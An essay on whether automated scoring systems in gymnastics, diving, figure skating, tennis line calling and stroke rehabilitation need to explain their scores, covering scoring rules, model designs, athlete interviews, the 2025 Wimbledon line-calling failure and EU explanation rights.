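# Explaining automated scores in sport and rehabilitation, and what happens to trust when machine and human judges disagree

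## How performances are scored by people and by machines

An automated judge is a computer system that turns a recording of a performance into a score or a ruling, whether it decides alone or advises people. Developers have built such systems for gymnastics, diving and figure skating, and for the exercises that patients do after a stroke or an injury. Many of them produce a number without reasons. Matsuyama, Kawaguchi and Lim (2023), who describe an automated figure skating judge in *IRIS*, object that a system like this cannot justify its decisions as human judges do. Others go further and argue that athletes, officials and patients will not accept a machine's scores until the machine explains them. The natural comparison for that claim is with human judges, who explain their scores less than one might assume.

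Some sports need judges because a clock can't settle the result as it does in a sprint. Figure skating has no equivalent of a ball going through a hoop, as Rai and Kovashka put it in *Rubric-Constrained Figure Skating Scoring*, so somebody has to assess what the skater did and how well. Judges do this with a rubric, the written criteria, values and deductions for scoring a performance. They work as a panel, whose marks combine into the official score, because one judge is not enough. Standaert (2026) points out in *AI is coming to Olympic judging* that judges assess movements lasting a fraction of a second, often from a poor angle and for hours on end.

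### From a panel's marks to a score

Diving has the simplest arithmetic. Under World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024), each judge awards between 0 and 10, in half points, for the overall impression of the starting position and approach, the take-off, the flight and the entry. An award of 7.0 to 8.0 means "good" and 8.5 to 9.5 "very good". The judges must ignore the dive's difficulty, which is applied afterwards as a multiplier. World Aquatics' *Degree of difficulty* (2024) defines this multiplier as the sum of five components. On the three-metre springboard, for instance, one and a half somersaults contribute 1.5 to the sum and three and a half contribute 2.8.

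Suppose seven judges award 7.0, 7.5, 7.5, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.5 for a dive with a difficulty of 3.2. The officials cancel the two highest awards (8.5 and one 8.0) and the two lowest (7.0 and one 7.5). They add the remaining 7.5, 8.0 and 8.0 to get 23.5, then multiply by 3.2 for a score of 75.2. World Aquatics' *Diving World Cup Additional Rules and Regulations 2026* (2026) keep the seven-judge panel for individual events, and World Aquatics' *Major Changes to the Competition Regulations (Sport)* (2026) lists no change to the calculation.

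Cancelling the extremes protects the diver from a single eccentric or dishonest judge. If the judge who gave 8.5 had given 10, the score would still be 75.2. However, three judges acting together could get one inflated award counted. Small differences in the middle of the panel also affect the score. If one of the judges at 8.0 had given 7.5, the score would drop to 73.6. Under the rules, judges deduct half a point to two points for many faults "according to their opinion", but each displays only the award, so the diver sees seven numbers without the faults behind them.

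Gymnastics separates difficulty from quality more thoroughly, by giving them to different judges. In the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) rule book, the Code of Points, the men's edition for 2025–2028 sets the following rules for every apparatus except the vault. One jury determines the difficulty score. It counts the dismount and the seven highest-valued other elements, each worth between 0.1 and 1.0, and adds points for covering the required groups of movements and for certain connections. A second jury determines the execution score, which measures how cleanly the gymnast performed. Each of its judges starts from 10 and, regardless of how difficult the element is, deducts 0.1 for a small error, 0.3 for a medium one, 0.5 for a large one and 1.0 for a fall.

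With seven execution judges, only the middle three deduction totals count. If the totals are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, the average of the middle three is 1.4 and the execution score is 8.6. Adding a difficulty score of 5.8 would give 14.4, before any penalty, such as one for a routine that is too short.

Some rules in the Code set exact angles, which a machine can measure. A strength hold that deviates by 45° from the correct horizontal position earns no difficulty value, and on most apparatus neither does a twist that ends more than 90° off. Other rules leave much to the judge's discretion. The difficulty jury is to decide on the basis of "gymnastics sense", and it is much less clear what a machine would measure to do that. The execution jury should not deduct when a gymnast alters an otherwise faultless element for special effect.

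In figure skating, each element of a programme, such as a jump, spin or step sequence, has a base value, which judges raise or lower with a grade of execution (GOE) from −5 to +5. The International Skating Union (ISU) limits the panel to nine judges and averages their marks for each element after dropping the highest and lowest (*Figure Skating Judging System*). The grade reflects both the good and bad aspects of the element, though the rules sometimes limit the choice. Under the ISU's 2025 judges' handbook, if a skater falls in a choreographic sequence, judges must subtract 5 from a starting grade of at most +2, so the only possible grades are −3, −4 and −5.

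A separate technical panel decides whether a skater completed a jump's rotation, and a few degrees can change the score substantially. Under the ISU (2026) guidelines for the 2026–27 season, an under-rotated jump, which falls short by more than a quarter of a turn but less than half, keeps 80% of its base value, and the judges also lower its grade. A downgraded jump, which falls short by half a turn or more, counts as the same jump with one rotation fewer. Rai and Kovashka give base values of 8.0 for a triple Axel and 3.3 for a double, so an under-rotated triple Axel starts from 6.4 and a downgraded one from 3.3.

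The skater gets an itemised score sheet afterwards. Matsuyama and colleagues reproduce one from the 2014 European Championships, on which Viktoria Helgesson's triple toe loop has a base value of 4.10. Nine judges gave it −3, −2, 0, −2, −2, −2, −3, −1 and −1, on a scale that then ran from −3 to +3. Dropping the highest and lowest grades, the 0 and one −3, leaves an average of about −1.86. Each grade on this jump was worth 0.7 of a point, which makes a GOE of −1.30 and a score of 2.80. The sheet shows where the skater lost points, but not what the judges disliked. It also shows that trained judges watching the same jump gave grades spanning half the scale. Rai and Kovashka call skating judges fairly consistent and cite 96% agreement on performances, but judges who agree to that extent can evidently still differ widely on a single element.

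### Rating a patient's movement

Therapists usually work alone when they rate a patient's movement, so there is no panel to average out a mistake. The Fugl-Meyer Assessment, which Axel Fugl-Meyer and colleagues published in 1975, is a widely used scale for people recovering from a stroke. Its section on the arm and hand has 33 items, each worth up to 2 points, for a maximum of 66. In one item, the patient raises a straight arm forward to shoulder height. The therapist gives 2 if the arm gets there with the elbow straight and without drifting out to the side, 1 if the elbow bends or the arm drifts partway through the lift, and 0 if either happens as soon as the lift begins.

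The steps are deliberately coarse so that two therapists have a fair chance of agreeing. As a result, a patient can improve noticeably and still score 1. Unlike a sports score, this score helps the therapist follow recovery and plan treatment, so even a correct score is of limited use if it doesn't show what went wrong.

### Two ways to build an automated judge

Action quality assessment (AQA) is the computer vision task of estimating how well someone performed a movement. AQA systems usually predict the score that experts would give.

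An end-to-end model is a neural network that developers train to go straight from video to score, with no intermediate steps defined by people. Developers usually start by cutting the video into short windows. Matsuyama and colleagues use windows of 16 frames, about half a second, so a short programme of about three minutes yields up to 356. A network converts each window into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the shapes and motion in it, and further layers combine the vectors into one predicted score. During training, a procedure compares each prediction with the panel's score, commonly by squaring the difference, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Developers don't specify what an under-rotated jump looks like, or that under-rotation matters. People call such a model a black box because the numbers inside it need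 not correspond to anything in the rubric, so they can see the score but not how the model reached it.

The alternative is a pipeline that measures the body and then applies rules. Software locates the athlete's joints in each image and, with several cameras, reconstructs their positions in three dimensions. It then calculates angles, rotations and the length of holds, and another program compares these measurements with the thresholds in the rubric. For example, if a gymnast's body is 50° from horizontal in a strength hold, the element gets no difficulty value. An official can check separately whether the joints are in the right place, whether the angle is correct and whether the rule applies. The Judging Support System, which Fujitsu developed with FIG, works this way. A pipeline can still contain a black box, since the software that finds the joints is normally a neural network. It also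 needs written thresholds, and the diving rules give none for deciding whether a run is "aesthetically pleasing".

Many systems fall in between. For example, Matsuyama and colleagues' system is a neural network, but it has to produce the separate marks on the skating score sheet before it gives a total.

Most AQA systems learn from past human scores, and developers then test them against other human scores. A common test is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the model's ranking of performances with the panel's and equals 1 when the two match. It ignores scoring errors that do not change the order, so a model that scored every skater five points too low would still get a 1. It also treats the panel's ranking as correct. If the panel overlooks a rotation fault and the model catches it, the test counts any resulting difference in ranking as the model's error.

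Scoring standards also change. Matsuyama and colleagues trained their system on 150 videos of competitions between 2008 and 2014, before the ISU widened the GOE scale. Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* reports that the ISU kept its system for 2026–27 but told officials to apply it more strictly. A model that reproduced last season's marks perfectly would presumably now be too generous. The 2014 sheet also has five marks for the programme as a whole, whereas Golden Skate lists three for the current season: composition, presentation and skating skills. When the rules change, developers can edit a threshold in a pipeline, but they need new scores to retrain an end-to-end model, and none exist at the start of a season.

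### Four things people call an explanation

People who want an automated judge to explain a score may be looking for any of four things, and people arguing about the subject often confuse the four. For example, a system might rule a triple Axel under-rotated.

Showing the evidence means letting people see what the system recorded or measured, such as a freeze-frame of the landing with the blade's direction and the amount of missing rotation marked. A spectator can check this by eye without knowing how many points depend on it. Giving the reason under the rules means explaining how the measurement led to the score. For example, the jump keeps 80% of its base value because it was short by more than a quarter of a turn but less than half. A coach needs this explanation to contest the ruling, and officials can give it without a picture.

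Revealing how the model computes could mean opening the source code or the weights, or producing a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the output. This mainly helps engineers. Matsuyama and colleagues consider heat maps for diving scores too technical for practising athletes. Publishing how well the system performs means reporting results across many jumps, such as how often its rulings were wrong over several thousand jumps, and whether the errors were more frequent for some skaters or camera positions than for others.

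A system can offer one of these without the others. An end-to-end model may have low published error rates but give no reason for any single score. A pipeline may cite the correct rule for a measurement that is 20° out, and so give a clear reason for a wrong ruling.

Human panels also do poorly on this list. A diving panel gives the diver scores without reasons, and nobody can inspect how a judge arrived at 7.5. World Aquatics does have delegates oversee evaluations of the judging at its World Cup, which provides some check on the judges' performance. Anyone who requires all four from a machine is asking for more than athletes have ever had from human judges. That may well be justified, but it needs a separate argument.

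### Trust, acceptance, fairness and reliance

It matters whether an explanation is meant to support trust, acceptance, perceived fairness or appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system at some risk to oneself because one expects it to judge competently and without bias. Acceptance means agreeing to or putting up with something, such as the system's use in a competition or a particular score. Perceived fairness is a person's view of whether they were treated rightly. It includes procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a judge or machine reached the decision, as distinct from whether the person liked the result. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

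An athlete can easily accept a score, trust how it was measured, or think it fair without doing all three. A gymnast may accept a score because the rules leave her no choice, yet trust nothing about the system that produced it. A skater may fully trust the measurement of his jump and still think it unfair to lose points over a few degrees that no human judge would have noticed.

Appropriate reliance is the only one of these that a questionnaire cannot establish, because researchers have to know which rulings were correct. Suppose a machine rules on whether 100 jumps were under-rotated and gets 90 right. An official who follows every ruling also gets 90 right. A sceptical colleague overrules the machine 20 times, correcting 8 errors but reversing 12 correct rulings, and gets 86 right. A more discerning colleague overrules it 9 times, correcting 7 errors and reversing 2 correct rulings, and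 gets 95 right. An explanation that persuaded all three to trust the machine completely would leave each with 90 correct decisions, which is an improvement for the sceptic but a decline for the most discerning official.

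## Who is owed an explanation, and why accuracy may not be enough

### What people in gymnastics want

The best evidence on who wants reasons from an automated judge comes from gymnastics, where researchers interviewed people in the sport while FIG was introducing the Judging Support System. *Paradoxical Tensions Related to AI-Powered Evaluation Systems in Competitive Sports* (Mazurova, Standaert and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 52 people between May 2019 and March 2021: 20 international judges, 11 gymnasts, eight coaches, seven fans and two people each from FIG, Fujitsu and the technical staff of national federations. The researchers asked everyone about accuracy, bias and trust. They also asked the gymnasts whether judges explained their results, whether somebody should, and whether they would prefer explanations in words, pictures or both.

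The gymnasts wanted explanations. One, given the pseudonym John, said, "The judges don't tell us what exactly we get the deduction for." At international competitions, gymnasts and coaches got no official account of the deductions and could not talk to the judges. A team could file an inquiry, a formal request to review the difficulty score, but the head judge could raise or lower the score without saying why. One judge doubted that panels could explain much more, since judges note deductions in their own ways and few can use the whole official set of symbols. Before a competition, gymnasts could ask at a training session how large the deduction for a fault would be.

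Many interviewees expected to get more explanation from the machine than from the panel, although the judges knew fairly little about how it worked. Mazurova and colleagues call this a paradox, since people expected explanations from a system that was partly a black box. It seems less paradoxical if we separate explaining a score from explaining the neural network. A pipeline can show a gymnast the angle of her hips and the deduction for it, which would be more than she gets from a panel, even if nobody can follow how the network located her hips.

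Most of the fears had little to do with opacity, so a clear account of each deduction would do little to address them. One judge, Edward, worried that the system was "too perfect" and would penalise deviations that human judges overlook. A gymnast described a handstand on the high bar that a judge would accept but a machine would measure at 97°, costing him a tenth of a point. A coach pointed out that the developers could build in a tolerance, but that this would weaken the case for using a computer at all. Judges also feared for their own role. Bob, who takes unpaid leave or holiday to judge abroad, predicted that experienced judges would quit if international events no longer needed them, leaving coaches and athletes without their advice. Another judge said that her small federation could not afford the system. Several people doubted that a computer could assess artistry, and one found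 it weird to imagine gymnasts saluting it.

Allen, Fenton and Parry, in *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, interviewed nine people about the same system. They included two current international gymnasts, a former one, coaches, two FIG judges, a press relations manager and a Youth Olympics team leader, and some had held several roles. Six were concerned that the system could judge only part of the sport, while only two worried about its accuracy. Five people raised each of three other concerns: software crashes, the loss of judges and the loss of gymnasts' individual flair.

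None of Allen and colleagues' six questions was about explanation, so we can conclude little from the fact that nobody listed a lack of reasons as a concern. Even so, four of the nine participants thought the system would make gymnastics easier to understand, and the press relations manager said that audiences "want to know why things happen". A former gymnast expected it to help officials justify scores to athletes and coaches. One of the current gymnasts wanted to find out in training whether an extra turn would count.

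Nearly all nine believed they had seen or suffered an injustice in a competition. The press relations manager said bias is "something that gymnasts just accept". This counts against the claim that athletes won't accept unexplained scores. They have accepted them for decades, in the sense that they keep competing, but they lack confidence that the scores are fair.

Mazurova and colleagues go further and conclude that people become more willing to accept unfavourable results as the process becomes, or seems to become, more transparent. Their interviews can't establish this, because they recorded expectations. An experiment would compare people who had received an explanation for a bad score with people who had not. The conclusion also raises a concern about appropriate reliance, because an explanation that only seems transparent might win the same acceptance.

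### Five arguments for requiring an explanation

The most familiar argument for explaining automated scores is accountability. Human judges answer to a rubric, so whoever runs a machine that takes over their work should take over that obligation and must show how each score follows from the rubric. But human judges don't meet this obligation by explaining their scores. FIG reviews their marks afterwards, and judges told Mazurova and colleagues that it compares how they score gymnasts from their own country with how they score gymnasts from its closest rival. Judges who unreasonably favour one side face sanctions.

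The equivalent for a machine would be a record of its errors, which an independent body checks and publishes. That should satisfy federations and the public, and such a record could be kept even for an end-to-end model. Sanctions are harder to transfer, because the threat of a red card deters a judge but not software. Somebody at the federation or the supplier therefore has to answer for the system's mistakes and have the power to withdraw it.

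Individual athletes have a better claim to an explanation because they should be able to challenge a wrong ruling, and an athlete can't do that effectively without knowing what the ruling was and what it was based on. If a gymnast expected a difficulty score of 5.8 and received 5.4 with no explanation, she would have to guess whether the judge had rejected an element, downgraded one or missed a connection. She and her coach need the reason under the rules and the measurement behind it, but the source code wouldn't help them.

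They would also need the reason quickly, because an explanation that arrives the next morning is no help when a score must be challenged within a minute. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, an inquiry lifted the American gymnast Jordan Chiles into third place. Standaert recounts that the Romanian delegation then objected that her team had missed the one-minute limit by four seconds.

The argument that athletes need explanations to contest rulings applies only to rulings they are allowed to contest, and gymnasts cannot appeal their execution scores. If a federation explained those scores without allowing appeals, a gymnast could see a mistake in her score but would have no way to correct it. Athletes also don't need reasons for every challenge, though they need them more when more things could have gone wrong. Tennis players used to challenge line calls successfully without being given reasons, because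 they had seen the ball and the only question was whether it was in or out.

A third argument is that automated judges will sometimes be wrong or biased, and somebody has to find these errors, which scores alone may not reveal. Bob pointed out that if the software misplaces the joints of gymnasts with a certain body type, it will repeat the error every time. Another judge mentioned bow-legged gymnasts, whose legs don't visibly close. One interviewee had heard that the system had difficulty tracking very small gymnasts and people with darker skin, though Mazurova and colleagues did not test this.

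But an explanation of a single score would be a poor way to catch such errors, because a pipeline can produce a clear explanation for a deduction based on a joint it located wrongly. Auditors need results across many gymnasts, broken down by body type, skin colour and camera position. Once they find a pattern, engineers need to see how the system computes scores in order to fix it.

They will also need the recordings. *Faster, more accurate?*, a study of AI in taekwondo video review, compared the machine's decisions with those of international referees and found nine disagreements. An expert panel classed two as errors by the AI and the other seven as "controversial". Even specialists with time to discuss the cases did not find either side plainly wrong in most of them.

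Others argue that judges should tell athletes what to change, because athletes use scores to improve and a total doesn't give them that information. The Judging Support System could do this well, since it can report the height of a jump or the angle of a turn. But a sprinter's time is a legitimate result even though it contains no advice about her start. In competition, the judge owes athletes a correct score, and helping them improve is the coach's job. The argument comes much closer to showing that an explanation is required in rehabilitation, where the score is meant to guide treatment.

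Finally, a sport's rules have authority partly because the people in it accept them. To accept an automated judge meaningfully, people need some understanding of it, so a federation should explain the system before using it. They don't need every technical detail. Athletes agree to drug tests without knowing the chemistry, but they do need to know what the test is for, how often it goes wrong and what they can do if it does.

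Everyone in the sport, including fans, is owed a plain account of which rules an automated judge applies and how well it performs. Reasons for individual scores would add little. The 2025 X Games did not meet even this standard. Organisers tested AI scoring in the snowboard SuperPipe while human judges decided the results, but Standaert found no public comparison of the two sets of scores. People argued about the system without knowing whether it agreed with the judges.

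Explanation also can't replace a decision about what the sport should be. Suppose judges have always accepted a handstand 7° off vertical, but the machine deducts for it. A gymnast may understand the deduction and still object that nobody asked her whether the standard should change.

### The case for accepting an unexplained score

The obvious reply to all five arguments is that people already accept unexplained scores from human judges. If a machine ranks performances more accurately, without fatigue or national bias, then refusing to use it until its scores can be explained means keeping less accurate judges who don't explain theirs either. Athletes would then lose medals to avoidable errors.

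This is a serious objection, and saying that human judges could explain themselves if asked doesn't answer it, because in competition nobody may ask. A better answer is that a panel checks itself, since different judges make different mistakes and the scoring rules discard the extreme scores. A single machine makes the same mistake everywhere, with no other scores to offset it. However, this shows that a machine needs more testing than a human judge, not necessarily that it needs to explain its scores.

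The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. He would restrict an opaque tool to the exact tasks researchers have validated it for, compare it with existing practice in trials, and keep checking it after doctors start to use it.

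London's argument is good, but it applies only partly to sport. A diagnostic tool can be accurate in a straightforward sense, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, but in much of sports scoring, accuracy just means agreement with a panel. The argument also depends on ignorance of nature. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to justify their decisions. A scoring rubric is closer to engineering, because people wrote it and know that a fall is a full-point deduction. If a system can't show whether it made that deduction, the reason is how its developers built it, not a lack of knowledge about biology.

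Even in medicine, the need for an explanation seems to depend largely on how much the machine decides. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations. By analogy, a system that flags a possible fault for a judge to check on video needs less justification than one that sets the score by itself.

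### Ball-tracking and its hidden margin

Tennis looks like the best counterexample to the claim that people need explanations. According to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025), all men's ATP Tour events and many women's tournaments use automated line calling. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with the technology in 2025, after nearly 150 years. Presumably few players could describe how it works.

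Several cameras film the ball, and software finds it in each image and combines the views to calculate its position in three dimensions. No camera captures every instant, so the software estimates the path between images, calculates where the ball touched the ground and compares that spot with a model of the line. The replay that spectators see is a drawing of this calculation, though it is easy to mistake for a recording.

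In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans object that the drawing hides the margin of error. The makers of Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, had given its average error as 3.6 mm but had not said how the errors were distributed. Collins and Evans calculated that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, or 4.5 mm. About one measurement in 20 would then be off by more than 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. Hawk-Eye later claimed an average error of 2.2 mm, according to The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye, The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate*. By the same calculation, one measurement in 20 would be off by more than about 5.5 mm.

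Errors of this size matter only when the ball lands near the line, but those are the calls players tend to challenge. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye ruled that a shot by Rafael Nadal was in by 1 mm, after the line judge had called it out. Roger Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off and complained that it was "killing me". If the error has a standard deviation of 4.5 mm and nothing else is known about where the ball landed, a ball measured as 1 mm in would be out about two times in five, but spectators saw only a mark touching the line.

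The official test allowed for such mistakes. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that a system could pass even if it wrongly called a ball that landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge, provided its measurement was off by no more than 10 mm. For example, it could measure a ball that was 4 mm out as 2 mm in and still pass. Collins and Evans estimate that the test included only about 6 to 15 balls that close to the line. They also question whether "in by one millimetre" means anything on grass, because the painted edge is uneven and the ball is covered in fuzz.

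Cricket deals with this more openly. Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?* contrasts tennis with cricket, which shows when Hawk-Eye is uncertain and leaves those cases to the umpire. A review overturns the umpire's decision only if more than half the ball would have hit the stumps, as The Roar explains, so a cricketer can see why a close call stood without understanding the software.

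Besides an error bar, Collins and Evans want machines to remove people's random errors but reproduce their systematic ones, so that the technology changes the game as little as possible. For example, a fast ball that just touches the line may skid and look out to everyone watching, so the machine would call it out too. In gymnastics, the machine would keep the panel's tolerance for a slightly crooked handstand, as several interviewees wanted. But favouring one's own country is also a systematic error, so a federation would have to choose which errors to preserve and tell athletes what it chose.

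So tennis shows that athletes will tolerate a system whose workings they can't follow, but not that a reputation for accuracy is enough. The missing information here was about the system's performance, and supplying it didn't require any understanding of the software.

### When the line calling failed

Wimbledon's first year without line judges also revealed a problem that an average error figure would not have shown. The BBC's *'Human error'* describes a fourth-round match on Centre Court in which Sonay Kartal hit a backhand long and the system made no call. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, stopped playing. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play, made a phone call, announced that the system had been unable to track the point, and ordered a replay. Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game if he had called the ball out, but Kartal won the replayed point and then the game.

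The organisers later found that someone had switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls, and Helwerth made two of them himself without knowing why it hadn't. The rules allowed him to make the third as well, and required a replay only if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. "They stole the game from me," she complained at the time, although she went on to win the match.

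The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, called it human error and declined to say who had made it (AP, 2025). The club told Sky Sports that it had changed the system. The law firm Burges Salmon (2025) describes a later failure in the tournament, when officials had to replay another point because the system announced a "fault" in the middle of a rally.

Other players had already voiced doubts. Emma Raducanu called some of the decisions "dodgy". Belinda Bencic said that she usually liked the technology but that it was not correct at this tournament. Iga Swiatek also had doubts but said that she "has to trust" the calls, which sounds more like acceptance than trust. Karen Khachanov had a different complaint, telling RNZ (2025) that the court felt too big and players felt lonely without line judges. The club's chair, Debbie Jevans, maintained that players had asked for the system.

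There was no ruling to explain to Pavlyuchenkova. The system is silent when a ball is in, so nobody on court could tell from its silence that someone had turned it off. A warning light would have been more useful than any account of the algorithm. She asked for video review and for umpires who take the initiative. Players could previously use the machine to check the line judges, but in 2025 they had no challenges or video replays to check the machine.

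The failure is therefore a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that each call needs an explanation. It supports presenting the evidence, reporting when the system is not working, and giving a person the confidence to overrule the system.

### Is scoring a routine like locating a ball?

Tennis can use automated line calls with so little explanation partly because a line call concerns a physical fact. Testers can check the system's call by filming the bounce with a faster camera. Some questions in judged sports also concern physical facts, such as whether a hold was more than 45° from horizontal or a jump was a quarter of a turn short.

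In freestyle taekwondo, athletes perform a routine to music. *Revisiting judging reliability in taekwondo freestyle Poomsae* found that judges marked harmony and expression of energy consistently when they scored a performance again, but not creativity or the use of music and choreography. Agreement between judges was limited on all of these. The rules don't define the artistic components in enough detail, so each judge may apply a different standard. When judges share no standard for creativity, a faster camera can't determine the correct mark. In Olympic breaking, however, where judges compare performers directly, the artistic marks were more reliable than the technical ones, so the taekwondo results don't show that artistry can't be judged reliably.

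Even when judges disagree, a model could learn to predict their average mark with a small error. That would make it a close imitation of the panel, but it wouldn't establish that an athlete deserved her mark. If she asks why her choreography earned less than a rival's, only reasons that people in the sport recognise as relevant could justify the difference. Marks like these most need explaining and will be the hardest for a machine to explain well, which is a reason to leave them to people for now.

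Scoring a gymnastics routine also involves far more decisions than calling a ball in or out. A tennis player who hears "out" knows exactly what the machine decided, but a gymnast who sees 13.9 is seeing the sum of dozens of rulings. Even if every ruling was a simple measurement, she can't tell from the total which one was wrong. Proven accuracy can justify using such a system, but she would still need the itemised reasons to contest her score.

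### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

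The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

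For an automated score, the explanation owed is mostly a reason under the rules. A gymnast, for example, could be told that her hold earned no value because her body was 50° from horizontal, and that it would have counted at 44°. Publishing the weights of an end-to-end model would not give her such a reason.

It is uncertain whether the GDPR gives a gymnast this right. If human judges only consult the machine, the decision may not be solely automated. But the Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as the decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A panel that always adopted the machine's score might fall under that ruling. The effects must also be significant. Losing an Olympic place and its funding might qualify, but losing a tenth of a point at a club competition surely would not. It is also uncertain whether the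 GDPR covers FIG, which has its seat in Switzerland, although the regulation can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour inside it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services. The decision must also significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

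Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It depends on the category of high-risk systems in Annex III, and an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027. People therefore can't safely count on using Article 86 before then.

Sports judging is not on the list. A professional athlete might argue that a club used the system to evaluate her as an employee, which is a listed use, but that argument would be hard to make for an amateur scored by an international federation. Rehabilitation software is not clearly covered either. Systems that count as high-risk because they are medical devices fall under a different annex, to which Article 86 does not apply. The article might apply, however, if a public authority used a score to decide someone's eligibility for healthcare or benefits. For now, an athlete who wants reasons for a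 score is much more likely to get them through her federation's rules than through a court.

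## Why an end-to-end model's score is hard to explain

An end-to-end model can produce the right score for a routine without identifying the faults, the rules they broke or the points deducted for each one.

### From frames to one number

*Interpretable Long-term Action Quality Assessment* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A network called a feature extractor turns each clip into a vector of, say, a thousand numbers. Developers often use an existing extractor. Dong and colleagues use ones that others had trained on Kinetics, a large collection of short videos of human actions, and leave the weights fixed. Such a network is good at telling one activity from another, which is a much coarser task than telling a straight knee from a slightly bent one.

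The next step, pooling, typically averages the vectors of all the clips, f₁ to f_L, to give f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_L)/L. A few further layers, called the regression head g, turn this average into the predicted score s = g(f̄). Training adjusts the weights to make (s − y)² small on average, where y is the panel's score.

Averaging over a whole routine gives brief events little weight. Dong and colleagues divide skating programmes of about 2 minutes 50 seconds into 136 clips, so a fall that fills two clips would make up 1.5% of a plain average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLCR*, warn that a single summary of a long routine can hide short errors that strongly affect the score.

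The calculation has no variable for how far a knee bends. Some of the thousand numbers may rise when a knee bends, but training doesn't require this, because the loss depends only on the final score. The numbers also don't have fixed meanings. The head first multiplies the average vector, f̄, by a table of weights, W. An engineer could mix the thousand numbers using any reversible linear transformation, A, and undo the mixing in the weights. Since Wf̄ = (WA⁻¹)(Af̄), every score would stay the same, although each number would stand for something else.

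The panel's score doesn't show which faults the judges penalized. Suppose they take 0.5 off one gymnast for a bent knee and 0.5 off another for a late twist. Both get 9.5 for execution, and the training procedure receives only that number. If the model deducts 0.3 too much for a landing and 0.3 too little for a knee in the same routine, its error on the total score is zero, so training on that routine corrects neither mistake.

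After pooling, an engineer could still read off what each clip contributed if the head were just a weighted sum, because the score would equal the average of separate clip scores. But heads usually have several non-linear layers, so the effect of one clip depends on the others. Even a clean breakdown by clip would show a gymnast when she lost points but not why. Some newer models divide a dive into stages such as take-off, flight and entry, but *StreamCoach* (2026) points out that their main output is still a score.

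### What a high correlation can hide

Developers usually defend such models by their accuracy, which they report as Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of performances and d is the difference between a performance's rank from the panel and its rank from the model.

Suppose a model ranks eight divers as the panel does but swaps third and fourth. The rank difference d is 1 for those two divers and 0 for the rest, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/504, or 0.976. That would be an excellent result in this field, but if the panel was right, the bronze medal goes to the wrong diver. Swapping seventh and eighth would also give 0.976, without affecting any medal.

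Published results are a little lower. *FineCausal* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.9447 on 3,000 dives, a quarter of which were kept for testing. In a field of eight, that would correspond to two or three pairs of adjacent divers ranked in the wrong order.

A real final would probably be harder for the model, since finalists' scores are close together. The collection covers 23 levels of difficulty, and three counted awards of 7.5 are worth 45 points at a difficulty of 2.0 but 78.75 at 3.5. A model that recognised the dive and always assumed average execution would therefore rank many dives correctly.

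Han and colleagues also report a relative error, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 5% of the score range if they used the formula that Dong and colleagues print. On a range of 0 to 100, the model could easily give a dive worth 75 a score of 70 or 80. An error of five points is about three times the effect of a half-point change in one judge's mark on a dive with a difficulty of 3.2.

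Correlations are not always highest where the scoring rules are clearest. In figure skating, Dong and colleagues got correlations of 0.717 for the technical score and 0.858 for the programme components, which cover the more artistic side. Perhaps the component marks follow a skater's general standard, which is visible throughout, while the technical score can depend on a few degrees of rotation in a single jump.

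### Heat maps

Engineers who want to know why a finished model gave a particular score usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates afterwards. The explanation's value depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the score.

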